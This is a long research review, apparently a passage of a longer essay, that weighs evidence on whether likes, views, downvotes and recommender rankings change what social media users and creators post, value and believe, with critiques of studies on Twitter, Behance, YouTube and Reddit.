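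Together, these studies suggest that habit weakens the influence of likes on frequent posters but doesn't remove it. In the Twitter model, "habit" means only that people keep posting at a similar pace. A teacher who uploads every Friday because her pupils expect it would count as habitual. The model would also classify a busy month during an election as partly habit.

Age seems to matter as well. In the Twitter sample, younger users and women relied slightly less on their past pace and more on likes. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* compares Instagram users and reports that adolescents learned faster from likes than adults did, although they posted less often. It also includes an experiment with memes in which a fall in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. The adolescents may have wanted likes for their own sake, but a teenager who takes likes as a sign that her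 friends like her would also be disappointed to get fewer.

Someone who posts ten times a day may be among the people least responsive to likes, so how often people post is a poor guide to whether they have adopted likes as a goal.

### Featured artists and unearned followers

People who make things for a living have more obvious reasons to want attention. Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, ran an experiment on Behance, Adobe's network where artists and designers show their portfolios. They randomly chose 658 artists whose work curators had already judged good enough to feature on the site. In August and September 2015, they featured one project by each artist in half the group. The other half waited until the experiment ended.

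Being featured put a project on Behance's front page, notified the artist's followers and added a permanent badge. In the first week, views of the artist's work rose by 43% and "appreciations", the site's version of likes, by 66%. Artists responded by posting about twice as many new projects as usual. They also viewed more of other people's work and left more comments on it.

Some of the artists seem to have made new work while people were watching, as well as posting what they already had. Huang and Narayanan had data on how long 138 of them spent in Adobe's design software, and that time rose by about 28% in the first week, though the increase was only marginally significant in this small group.

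The extra posting lasted about a week. Appreciations were still 28% above normal in the fourth week, but by then the artists were posting at their usual rate. Huang and Narayanan suggest that the artists got used to the attention. They may also have run out of finished projects, since a portfolio piece takes much longer to make than a tweet.

Artists with little past recognition responded most. In the two quarters of the sample with the fewest past appreciations, posting rose by 140% and 194% in the first week. In the quarter with the most, it rose by about 52%, and the increase was only marginally significant. Instagram users with many followers likewise responded more weakly. A little-known designer also has more to gain from being noticed, because a potential client may be seeing her work for the first time.

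The researchers concluded that attention from other users, not the site's endorsement, explained the change. They based this on a statistical analysis of how views and appreciations rose along with activity. But every featured artist got both the endorsement and the attention, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. An artist might work harder because they take the badge as proof of talent.

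An earlier experiment tried to separate people's motives for posting by giving Twitter users followers they had not earned. Toubia and Stephen's *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media*, published in its final version in 2013 as *Intrinsic vs. Image-Related Utility in Social Media*, studied users who made no money from posting. It distinguished the intrinsic utility of having people read what one writes from the image-related utility of being seen to have many followers.

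The two motives can have opposite effects on how much someone posts after she gains followers. A person who wants readers has more reason to write, because each post now reaches more of them. A person who wants to look popular keeps her new followers whether or not she posts again. Posting is useful to her mainly as a way to attract more, and each additional follower may add less to her image than the last. Suppose she has 100 followers, and that a second hundred would add 5 points to her prestige and a third hundred only 2. If an experimenter gives her the second hundred, attracting another hundred by posting would gain her 2 points instead of 5, so she has less reason to post.

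Toubia and Stephen created accounts to follow some users, then compared those users with others who received no such followers. According to Huang and Narayanan, the results showed that both motives were present, but image mattered more for most users. A Columbia Business School account of the work says Toubia and Stephen predicted that ordinary people would post less once posting stopped bringing them followers, while celebrities and companies would keep posting for the money.

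Huang and Narayanan point out that the added followers never liked or shared anything. A user who gained followers but no extra responses might have concluded that her posts were getting worse and so posted less. The experiment also depends on the assumption that each motive affects posting in the predicted direction.

Even if image was the main motive, these users may not have adopted the follower count as a goal. Some people may want a high count because looking popular brings friends, invitations or respect, while others may want the number to rise even if nobody is impressed. Both groups would have less reason to post after a gift of followers if each new follower mattered less to them than the last. So although the experiment separates wanting readers from wanting a large following, it can't show whether users wanted the following for its own sake or for what it would bring them.

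### From more posts to new goals

A chemistry teacher who has never cared about likes for their own sake still has a good reason to post more when her videos become popular, because she now teaches more people with each hour of filming. She would be posting more to serve her original goal, but on Twitter or Behance she would look the same as someone who had started to want likes.

The meme experiment comes closest to removing these other reasons, because likes from strangers in a 25-minute session could hardly bring anyone clients or a lasting audience. Participants may still have wanted to amuse people and taken the likes as a sign that they were succeeding. Or they may have chased likes as a game and forgotten about them when the session ended. The researchers could have tested whether participants wanted to amuse people by telling some of them that the likes were random.

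The effects are also far too small to suggest value capture, which requires the metric to dominate someone's reasoning. People spent an extra 8.4 seconds on Twitter per engagement, and waited about a tenth longer between memes when likes were scarce. These results suggest that likes are one of many influences on how much the average user posts. They don't rule out value capture in a minority of users, because averages would hide it.

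A steady posting rate also wouldn't show that someone's goals were intact, since the teacher could still post one video a week while replacing her lessons with explosions.

Posting more would be better evidence of a changed goal if people had to give up something they cared about to do it. In the meme experiment, posting one more meme took participants a few seconds, and they never had to choose between the meme they found funniest and one that would get more likes.

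## Why creators change what they make

Unlike participants in the meme experiment, professional creators often have to give something up for popularity, because the work they think is best may not reach the most people. Views also bring them money, clients or votes, so they have a reason to seek views whatever their goals are.

### Two teachers and one recommender

In the simplest models of this choice, creators want nothing except to be seen. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, call their version an exposure game. Each creator makes one item, and the recommender decides which item each viewer sees. One list of numbers describes what a viewer likes and another describes an item. The recommender multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get a match, *m*. The chance that viewer *v* sees item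 *i* is

$$P(v \text{ sees } i)=\frac{e^{m(v,i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m(v,j)/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers all the competing items. The parameter τ sets how much randomness the recommender adds, for example to find out what else people might like. When τ is zero, all viewers see their best match.

Suppose two chemistry teachers compete for the same viewers, of whom 45% want explanation and 55% want spectacle. A pure lesson scores 1 for explanation and 0 for spectacle, and a pure explosion video scores the reverse. The squares of the two scores must add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the other. A mixed video might score 0.63 for explanation and 0.77 for spectacle.

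| First teacher makes | Second teacher makes | First teacher's share, no randomness (τ = 0) | First teacher's share, some randomness (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Explosion | 45% | 48% |
| Explosion | Explosion | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed video | Explosion | 45% | 54% |
| Explosion | Mixed video | 55% | 46% |
| Mixed video | Mixed video | 50% | 50% |

When the ranking has no randomness, a teacher who makes lessons while her rival makes explosions gets 45% of the viewers. She gets 50% if she switches to explosions, and then neither teacher can gain by switching to lessons. The viewers who wanted explanation no longer get any. With some randomness, a teacher who moves from explosions to the mixed video raises her share from 50% to 54%. Once her rival copies her, neither can gain by making anything else. The teachers want the same thing in both cases, so whether they explain any chemistry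 depends on the ranking rule.

Hron and colleagues find more generally that a lot of randomness encourages creators to make work with broad appeal, while a little encourages them to specialise. Whether creators specialise also depends on production costs, which Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) add to a similar model in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*. Each creator in their model maximises the number of viewers they win minus the cost of production, which is the item's overall quality raised to a power, β.

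If two viewers want completely different things, a video that scores 1 with both has an overall quality of √2, or about 1.41, while two specialised videos have a quality of 1 each. If the cost of a video is its quality raised to the power β, the two specialised videos always cost 2 together, while the all-round video costs 1.41 when β is 1, 2 when β is 2 and 4 when β is 4. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that creators in this example specialise once β rises above 2, so creators who all chase views may still make different things.

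A platform can also take creators' reactions into account when it ranks posts. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a site funded by advertising. In the model, the best algorithm for the site recommends some posts that viewers would be better off not seeing, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more. The proposal from the Twitter boost experiment to show more posts by creators who respond most to engagement relies on the same idea.

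Real creators know less than the ones in these models. Hron and colleagues assume that creators can control exactly how the recommender classifies their work, and admit that this is unrealistic. They argue that popular YouTubers come fairly close to having this control, since they have detailed statistics, can learn by trial and error, and earn more when they get more views. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules.

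The models show that creators could transform their work without changing their goals. They can't show whether goals change in practice, because the theorist fixes the goal at the start. Like the reward-learning model of posting, they merge the two weights on likes, *w* and *r*, and give craft no value.

### Does demand create its own supply?

The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that on YouTube, demand creates its own supply. The site automatically measures audiences and shows creators the results, and creators adapt their videos to improve those results. Munger expects the site to change creators more than viewers, because YouTube is a small part of what viewers watch, read and hear, while creators spend much of their working day looking at audience figures.

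Munger compares two kinds of political YouTube channel. Affiliated channels have ties to an organisation such as a broadcaster, university or party. Independent channels belong to people who built their audiences on YouTube and often depend on donations, sponsors and merchandise. This gives independents more reason to cultivate committed fans, so Munger expected their audiences to be more engaged. The data cover 2,205 channels, 82% of them independent, with 1.4 million videos and 85 billion views over more than fifteen years.

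Throughout the period, independent channels got more likes per view than affiliated channels with the same politics. They generally got more comments per view too, except in the early years, when affiliated left-wing channels led, though with few videos. Professional norms may help explain why affiliation matters. Munger cites Christin's research on newsrooms, which found that American journalists used their standing among colleagues to shield their work from audience figures, while French newsrooms made the figures part of their routine.

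The comparison fits the argument but is a weak test of it. Viewers may comment more on independent channels because they feel they know the host, and because broadcasters often ignore comments or turn them off. More importantly, high engagement doesn't show that anyone changed their videos to get it. The data could hardly reveal such a change, because each channel has one political label, taken from its latest videos. A host who moved from the centre to the right counts as right-wing from the first upload.

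Munger also found that among right-wing independents, the number of videos rose well before the number of views did, which is the wrong order if creators were simply following views. They may have been responding to enthusiasm they saw elsewhere, such as in comments or at the 2016 election. The growth in videos also coincided with a wave of new channels that peaked in 2016. Munger's framework allows for this, since demand for a kind of video can attract new people who already want to make it, even if no individual creator changes.

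Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, looked more closely at which comes first. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube viewing histories for the months between. The surveys asked how willing people were to support illegal or violent action for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. People counted as having become more extreme if their answers moved towards extremism by more than one standard deviation above the average shift. Excluding anyone who had watched fewer than 50 videos left 52 people in this group and 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

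They then scored the words in videos for signs of extremism, such as anger, grievance and hostile talk about outsiders. The people who became more extreme had watched videos with 6.8% more anger and 13% more grievance than those the others watched. Videos from the 34 channels they particularly favoured contained 39.8% more anger than videos from channels they watched relatively little. About 70% of those 34 were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, so some of the difference is between news and entertainment.

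To find out whether channels led viewers or followed them, Chandio and Nithyanand used Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past can do. If the anger in new videos on Monday helps predict the anger in what people watch on Thursday, then production leads consumption. The researchers ran the test in both directions for each group.

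| Type of language | People who became more extreme | People whose views stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Each led the other, by 3 days | No clear lead |
| Grievance | No clear lead | No clear lead |
| Power | Production led by 5 days | No clear lead |
| Negative sentiment | No clear lead | Consumption led by 5 days |
| In-group | No clear lead | No clear lead |
| Out-group | Production led by 5 days | Consumption led by 5 days |

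Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that what channels produce is the dominant force, and that anger forms a feedback loop between viewers and channels. But production was dominant only among people who became more extreme. In the larger group, the two clear results both showed viewers influencing channels.

Chance could account for some of these results. Six of the 24 tests were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one (24 × 0.05 = 1.2). However, the table gives only the lag with the strongest result, which raises the number expected by chance. If the researchers tried every lag from one to five days and the tests were independent, that number would be about five. The tests overlap, so it is probably between one and five.

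The order of two changes also doesn't establish that the first influenced the second, as Chandio and Nithyanand acknowledge. When Russia invaded Ukraine, news channels covered it at once and many people watched over the following days. Production would lead consumption even if both were only responding to the war. The reverse result, where consumption leads production, needs care too, because the 286 people studied are a small sample representing an audience of millions and can't have changed YouTube's output themselves.

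### Audience capture

Chandio and Nithyanand link the anger result to "audience capture", a creator's drift towards what the existing audience rewards. The journalist Bari Weiss brought the phrase to a wide readership in a *New York Times* essay of May 2018, excerpted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Intellectual Dark Web* (2018). Her essay was about a loose group of commentators who had left mainstream outlets for podcasts and YouTube, and she credited the phrase to one of them, Eric Weinstein. Their fans loved stories about left-wing outrage, so the commentators might find it hard to stop telling them. Weiss thought this probably helped explain why some of them talked so much about the left and so little about threats from the right.

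Money is the obvious cause, since these commentators depended on their audiences for support. But a change in a creator's audience can also make one kind of work more rewarding than another. Suppose a commentator has 1,000 subscribers, half of whom prefer her videos criticising the left and half her videos criticising the right. Then one video criticising the left takes off and brings in 9,000 people who want more like it. Her next video criticising the left will suit 9,500 subscribers, and her next criticising the right only 500, although the two would have done equally well a week earlier. She might now stop criticising the right simply because she likes to be useful to her audience.

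Her beliefs may change as well. New subscribers will send her stories of left-wing outrage, many of them true, and few will send her the other kind. If she doesn't allow for this, she will start to see the left as a bigger threat than she did before. She would then make the same videos for a smaller audience, or for none, because she thinks they matter.

She has adopted a new goal or standard only if she comes to want the audience's approval for its own sake, or to judge her videos by it. We could test this by giving her a new channel under another name, with no subscribers and no income. If keeping the old audience was her only reason for changing, she should go back to criticising both sides. If her beliefs had changed, she would keep criticising the left. If she had come to want approval, she would make whatever the new audience liked.

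gurwinder.blog's *The Perils of Audience Capture*, a widely read essay from 2022, makes a much stronger claim. It describes audience capture as the "gradual and unwitting replacement of a person's identity". The argument starts from the sociologist Charles Cooley's idea that people form a sense of who they are by imagining how others see them. In a small community, those others know the person and care about them. Online they are strangers, who respond most to outlandish behaviour, so an influencer exaggerates whatever gets attention. The exaggeration becomes the influencer's brand, and eventually anything else feels false to both the influencer and the audience.

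The essay's main example is Nicholas Perry, who began on YouTube in 2016 by playing the violin and giving advice on veganism, and attracted little notice. A year later he gave up veganism and started filming himself eating huge meals. Viewers demanded bigger ones, and as Nikocado Avocado he gained more than six million subscribers across six channels. According to the essay, the persona had replaced his own personality, seemingly for good.

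Even in the essay's account, Perry's goals didn't clearly change. The essay begins by saying that he wanted to be big online, and he could have kept that aim throughout while swapping the violin for a better way to achieve it. In September 2024, Perry posted a video revealing that he had lost about 250 pounds, and said he had spent two years publishing old footage while he did so. His account may be flattering, but it hardly suggests that he could no longer tell himself from the role. Famous cases like this illustrate what audience capture might look like, but they can't show how common it is, because people rarely tell such stories about creators who didn't change dramatically.

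Some researchers have tried to establish whether a particular creator or their audience changed first. Commenters on Russell Brand's YouTube channel showed an interest in Covid scepticism before Brand turned to the subject, which suggests that he may have followed them. In *Audience Capture*, Jurg, Tuters and colleagues (2024) set out to compare the commentator Dave Rubin's titles and transcripts with his viewers' comments. But the order doesn't identify the cause, since a creator could follow an audience as a result of income, new beliefs or a new goal.

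### How creators describe their numbers

Creators can say something about their motives, although they may not fully know them. In *Architectures, algorithms and agency*, Olsson studied 15 YouTubers who made money from channels on specialised subjects such as archaeology, art history and desserts. Thirteen gave interviews averaging almost two hours, and two replied in writing.

Most of the 15 creators in the study used the numbers as evidence about their audience and checked them against other evidence. One, called Holly in the study, said a viewer might ask for more of some part of a video when the graph of viewing times showed that people had left during that part because it was too long. Three of the 15 said YouTube's statistics were no use to them. Munger cites a related study by Christin and Lewis, who found that a network of YouTubers accepted the metrics as credible signs of popularity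 but said they did not necessarily reflect quality. These attitudes fit a controlled proxy, though people with application capture might express them too.

Success seems to have been harder to handle than the routine figures. Three participants said their excitement gave way to intense anxiety after a video went viral. YouTube's dashboard compares each video's performance with others, so for months it showed one of the three "just how unsuccessful the rest of your content is". He became increasingly convinced that the hit was a fluke and that he was a failure.

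This is the closest the interviews come to application capture, because he was judging all his work, and himself, by one exceptional count. Other participants had more ordinary reasons to be anxious. One worried that she didn't know who her new viewers were, what they wanted or whether they would leave the next day. Anyone whose income depended on them might feel the same. Several resented depending on an algorithm that YouTube changed without telling them, and one compared it to a boss who has a new opinion every day about whether to pay.

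Some creators knowingly turned down views. Three younger women were uneasy about male viewers sexualising them, which they knew the algorithm tacitly rewarded. Concern for their safety also influenced their choices. One of them, an archaeology YouTuber called Hatshepsut in the study, said she could greatly increase her audience by wearing revealing clothes but would not compromise her integrity. Her refusal is good evidence that views did not dominate her choices, since she knew how to get more of them.

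Hatshepsut's channel also had the fewest subscribers of those Olsson lists, about 4,000, compared with 4.8 million for the largest. This could have many causes, but if refusing views keeps channels small, most viewers will rarely see the creators who refuse. People who judge by popular videos could then overestimate how much creators care about metrics.

Creators also limit how much feedback they read. Five participants followed a "24-hour rule", reading comments only on a video's first day. The most knowledgeable fans comment early, and abuse builds up later as the recommender brings in casual viewers. Four participants had stopped reading comments to protect their mental health. Since abuse was the problem, this is weak evidence on whether they worried that feedback would change their goals.

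The writer of the Weekly Thing, a newsletter, turned off click tracking for fear of being influenced by it. *On Audience Capture* (2022) describes how the writer's mailing service began to report which links readers clicked most. The newsletter was meant to follow the writer's own interests, and the writer felt certain that the report would influence what went into it. The post adds that even someone who felt uninfluenced couldn't prove it. Turning off tracking is a sensible precaution for someone who can't trust themselves to ignore a number, but it is possible only because the newsletter doesn't depend on clicks.

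Olsson's participants are a poor guide to creators in general. He recruited them from channels he already followed and from their contacts, and all of them were passionate about their subject, often since years before they started posting. People who had given up YouTube, or who would film anything that sold, were unlikely to be included.

### When the ranking changes

A change in ranking or pay tests creators' motives better than an interview does, because it changes what they gain from the same work. The best-known example is Facebook's 2018 move to favour posts from friends and family. Hron and colleagues mention two reactions to it, both reported by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the new ranking favoured junk and divisive material, and that his staff felt pressure to produce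 bad work or see their work fail. In Poland, political messages became more negative. One party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80%, and blamed the new algorithm.

By their own account, these publishers and parties were adapting to Facebook's algorithm. Peretti's staff still thought the work was bad, so they had not begun to judge it by engagement. The Polish team could say what it had changed and why, which suggests strategy rather than habit. But both had an interest in blaming Facebook, and a party that enjoyed attacking its opponents might well blame the algorithm. Stronger evidence would come from following the same parties after Facebook withdrew the reward, to see whether they became more positive again.

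YouTube made a change in roughly that direction in early 2019, when it began recommending fewer extremist and misleading videos. In Munger's data, the output of right-wing independent channels stopped growing from 2020. The timing is consistent with creators responding to exposure, but the pandemic and a presidential election fell in the same period, and YouTube was also removing channels and cutting off their advertising income. We also can't tell from a total for all channels whether creators went back to earlier work or left.

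Even a study that followed individual creators could mistake a changed audience for a changed goal. The commentator with 9,500 subscribers who want videos about the left may want to go back to criticising both sides. If YouTube stopped favouring attacks on the left, she would still have those subscribers and still need the income, so she might carry on for years without having adopted the platform's metrics as her own goals. Researchers would need to compare her with creators who faced the same change in ranking but had less to lose, such as those with another job.

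One of Olsson's participants, called Hannah Glasse in the study, responded to a ranking change in a way that simple models of exposure would probably not predict. Glasse makes dessert videos, and she believed that YouTube had once promoted originality but now promoted copies of whatever was already doing well. She could have made copies herself, but instead she began making videos criticising the companies that produce them in bulk, some of which she considered dangerous. These became the most watched videos on her channel, an irony she appreciated. She says she makes them because the copying angers her, though her choice would be stronger evidence of that if she had kept making them despite low viewership.

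## Whether public expression changes private opinion

Glasse says she criticises dessert companies because they make her angry. Success might have made her angrier, or just more willing to show it on camera, and her viewers couldn't tell which. Similarly, if people who earn nothing from posting become harsher after harsh posts get likes, their convictions may have hardened, or they may only have changed how they express them.

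### Outrage on Twitter

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied whether likes and shares encourage moral outrage. They counted a tweet as outraged if its author seemed to react to a moral wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and to blame someone or want them punished. Human raters labelled 26,000 tweets by this definition, and the researchers used the labelled tweets to train a classifier that was right about 75% of the time.

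They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court in 2018. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about United Airlines after a passenger was forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

People expressed more outrage on days after their outrage had drawn more likes and shares. The analysis controlled for how much they tweeted, how many followers they had, how outraged they had been over the past week and how well their other tweets did. If the likes and shares on someone's outraged tweets doubled, for example from five per tweet to ten, they sent 2–3% more outraged tweets on the next day they tweeted.

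A scandal that lasts two days could produce the same pattern, because people would get likes for their outrage on the first day and still be outraged on the second. The result held when the researchers controlled for events on particular days, but this control can't fully account for a quarrel that matters only to one user's circle.

Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect could add up over time. But the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. The researchers expected this, since these people would have less left to learn about what gets likes.

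### What is rewarded and what is normal

People can also learn to express outrage by watching others. Brady and colleagues call this norm learning and distinguish it from reinforcement learning, in which people adjust to the feedback on their own posts. The difference matters because someone who copies the people around her may not care how many likes she gets.

To look for norm learning, Brady and colleagues estimated the political leanings of the users, their followers and the accounts they followed, more than 27 million accounts in all. Users in more extreme networks expressed more outrage than equally extreme users in moderate networks. They also responded less to likes, perhaps because their feeds already showed them that outrage was acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that outraged people may also seek out extreme networks.

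Two experiments with 120 participants each avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to networks. In the first, liberal participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, all taking liberal positions. One group saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, while the other saw none. In each of 30 rounds, participants then chose to share either an outraged tweet or a neutral one and saw how many likes it received. Outraged tweets received more likes on average.

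In the first round, before anyone had received feedback, people who had seen an outraged network favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen a neutral one favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to one. Both groups then learned to choose outrage more often, but the odds rose by about 10% per round in the neutral network and 4% in the outraged one. The second experiment rewarded whichever kind of tweet was normal in the network, and feedback again had less influence in the outraged network.

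These experiments don't separate the two kinds of learning as cleanly as the names suggest. In the outraged network, the outraged tweets participants scrolled through showed about 250 likes each and the neutral ones about 25, so participants could see that outrage was popular as well as common. A cleaner test would use a network in which outrage was common but got few likes.

The experiments also can't show that people come to want likes, because the researchers told participants to get as many as they could and offered a possible bonus for doing so. They show that people given this goal quickly learn how to pursue it. Liberals were sharing liberal tweets, so they could choose outrage without endorsing a position they rejected.

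Brady and colleagues stress that they measured expressions of outrage, not the emotion, and that platforms may cause the two to differ. In a later study, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they tweeted, and asked other people to judge the users' outrage from the same tweets. The observers inferred more outrage than the users reported. Users may understate their anger, but the harshness of a tweet is evidently a poor measure of how outraged its writer felt.

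### Downvotes and reputation

Twitter users could tell that readers disliked a post mainly from a lack of likes or from hostile replies. Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion forums, also lets people downvote comments. Each user has a public total called karma, which rises with upvotes and falls with downvotes.

Deolankar, Fong and Sriram's *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation* finds that downvotes lead people to post more and to moderate their extreme language, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. The researchers followed 17,525 users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments. They couldn't simply compare people who got many downvotes with people who got few, because those who like controversy may both attract downvotes and post more.

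The researchers instead relied on people's tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. A fall in karma from 101 to 99 looks worse than a fall from 102 to 100, although both are losses of two points. Users who suffered the more noticeable drop were more likely to post again. Fong told Dolan that people tend to post more until their karma returns to its earlier level. They kept commenting in the forums that had voted them down, and tried new ones too.

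This is unusually good evidence that ordinary users pay attention to a visible metric, because the two groups lost the same number of points and differed only in how the loss looked. But it doesn't show that they want karma for its own sake. Deolankar and colleagues think users are protecting their reputations, and someone who overestimates the damage to her reputation has reason to work harder to repair it. Hiding karma from everyone except its owner, like hiding the chemistry teacher's likes from her colleagues, would help distinguish the two motives.

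To study tone, the researchers used software that rates how emotionally intense a comment is. When an intense comment's score on the platform fell below zero, its author tended to write more mildly the next time they mentioned the topic. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*, an account of an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers compared these comments with others by the same user whose scores fell without changing sign. This comparison makes it less likely that people were just calming down after an outburst. The researchers found no corresponding effect from positive feedback.

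The result covers only people who returned to the topic, not those who decided never to mention it again. It also does not show that people who softened their tone softened their opinions. Some may have kept their opinion and changed the wording to protect their reputation, while others may have been persuaded by the objections, and both groups would write the same milder comments.

### A test of private opinion

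A laboratory experiment at Leipzig University measured opinions separately from posts. Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, tested a theory that approval makes people more attached to the opinions they express, until they hold those opinions even when nobody is watching. The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants completed an anonymous online survey about humans and animals. Among 23 statements was "The killing and eating of animals is part of human nature", which they rated from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).
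2. Some of them came to a laboratory, where they rated that statement again and were told that two anonymous strangers would see their answer. They could spend the next five minutes explaining it. They then received two comments, supposedly from the strangers.
3. Everyone completed a second anonymous online survey, which those who had visited the laboratory took between zero and 14 days afterwards.

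The researchers invented the strangers and wrote ten supportive and ten critical comments for them, from which a computer picked at random. The sound of other participants typing made the exchange seem real. To keep opinions private, the researchers repeatedly promised permanent anonymity and let participants fill in the surveys wherever they liked. Participants had little reason to adjust their later answer to please anyone, because the supposed commenters would not see it.

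Under the theory, support should push people further towards the side they already took, criticism should push them back, and one comment of each kind should cancel out. The table gives the average change in agreement from the first survey to the last. The final two columns are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and diet.

| Comments received | People | Everyone | Those who first disagreed | Those who first agreed or were neutral |
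|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no laboratory visit) | 57 | +0.3 | +7.5 | −7.3 |
| Two supportive | 37 | −2.9 | +5.7 | −10.0 |
| Two critical | 54 | −3.6 | +3.9 | −8.2 |
| One of each | 81 | −6.3 | −1.1 | −16.1 |

People who received no comments drifted towards the middle, as often happens when someone who gave an extreme answer is asked again, so the effect of feedback is the difference from that group. Among people who first agreed, those who received supportive comments ended up about 3 points lower than those who received none. Among people who first disagreed, those who received critical comments ended up nearly 4 points lower than those who received none. The theory predicts higher scores in both cases.

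Mixed comments had the largest effect, although they should have had none. Agreement in that group fell by 6.3 points (0.26 standard deviations), a statistically significant change. The changes for supportive and critical comments were 0.10 and 0.15 standard deviations, and neither was statistically significant. When the researchers split people by their starting opinion, no group differed significantly from any other.

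Sarközi and colleagues conclude that social feedback has lasting effects on private opinion, though not the effects they predicted. Their results support the theory less than this suggests, because every group that visited the laboratory moved towards disagreement relative to the group that stayed away, whatever comments they received. Spending five minutes explaining their views on eating animals might have shifted participants' opinions without any feedback. The group that received mixed comments also agreed less than the others at the start, so randomisation had not made the groups alike.

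Individual answers were also noisy, moving by 15 to 18 points on average in every group, including the one that received no comments. The researchers suspect the slider caused some of this, since few people can hit the same point out of about 100 twice. They measured opinions only once after the laboratory session, so they couldn't tell whether an effect faded over the two weeks.

The experiment is a weak test of what years of likes might do, because it used only two comments from strangers. Sarközi and colleagues expect that changing opinions people care deeply about would take more frequent feedback from more people. Still, the experiment suggests that a little approval doesn't reliably strengthen a private opinion.

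### Believing what one has said

People may also come to believe what they say. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students an hour of dull tasks, then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable afterwards than students who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify lying but $1 was not, so the students who received $1 moved their opinion closer to what they had said.

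If the same holds online, someone who knowingly exaggerates for likes may be fairly unlikely to start believing her own posts, because she knows why she wrote them. She may be more likely to conclude that she means them if she began exaggerating gradually, without noticing the reward.

*When Posting Is Believing* reviews later experiments in which an audience mattered. Tice (1992) asked people to present themselves as outgoing or shy. They later described themselves the same way, but only if they thought others had been observing them. Gonzales and Hancock (2008) found a similar effect when people wrote a public blog post but not when they wrote in a private document. Walther and colleagues (2011) found that positive feedback strengthened the effect.

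*When Posting Is Believing* also reports an experiment on political opinion, with 302 students at the University of Amsterdam. They read two articles about a proposed ban on bicycle-sharing schemes, then saw comments from other students. Some saw a poll in which about 85% supported the ban, some saw one in which about 85% opposed it, and the rest saw no majority view. The students answered questions about the ban, then each wrote an opinion in one of four places: a Facebook group for their own degree course, a Facebook group for all the university's undergraduates, a forum where they used a nickname, or a private Word document. They answered the questions about the ban again after some unrelated ones.

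Students' writing leaned towards the majority in every setting. Their questionnaire answers then moved further in the direction of what they had written. This shift was stronger in Facebook groups with a more relevant audience, but it also occurred in other settings, so part of it may come simply from putting an argument into words. The second set of questions came in the same session, so it is unclear whether the shift lasted.

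Participants in the Amsterdam experiment received no likes for their opinions, and approval had no clear effect in the Leipzig study. Writing something may therefore change a person's mind more than the response to it does. Likes could still change opinions indirectly, if they change what people write and writing then changes what people think. The Twitter research supports the first step and the Amsterdam experiment supports the second, but neither followed the same people through both.

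*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities, asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks and surveyed them every week. It investigated why a few people dominate such discussions while most stay silent, but the same set-up would suit a test of whether public expression changes private opinion. Researchers could randomise likes and then compare people's posts with their anonymous survey answers each week.

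In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about the gap between their posts and their beliefs. They surveyed 390 American social media users and interviewed 20 of them. On average, participants agreed that their public and private opinions differed and that they felt inclined to conform. About 29% said they amplified their true opinions. One participant wanted to call for a ceasefire in Palestine but posted milder opinions for fear of being called antisemitic.

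People who can describe such a gap have evidently kept a private opinion distinct from what they post. But the survey would miss anyone whose beliefs had already changed to match their posts, because they would report no gap.

### A changed opinion is not a changed goal

People can also pursue likes without changing their minds. Kanik and Hakobyan (2026) model users who enjoy getting likes and seeing posts they agree with, and who tailor what they say to attract attention. The model assumes that these users' opinions never change, just as the models of creators assume that they want only exposure, so it shows only that tailoring posts doesn't require a change of opinion.

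Suppose a woman who mildly opposes the bicycle ban finds that furious posts about it get more likes, and starts writing them. She might come to hate the ban while caring no more about likes than before, and she would then give a stronger answer in an anonymous survey. Or she might come to want likes for their own sake while still thinking the ban a minor nuisance, and her anonymous answer wouldn't change. The Leipzig design could detect only the change in her opinion of the ban.

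If posts that support the ban got the likes instead, her response would tell these changes apart, much as a new audience would for the political commentator, provided that likes brought her nothing else. If both had changed, she would have to choose between getting likes and saying what she believed, and her choice would show which mattered more to her.

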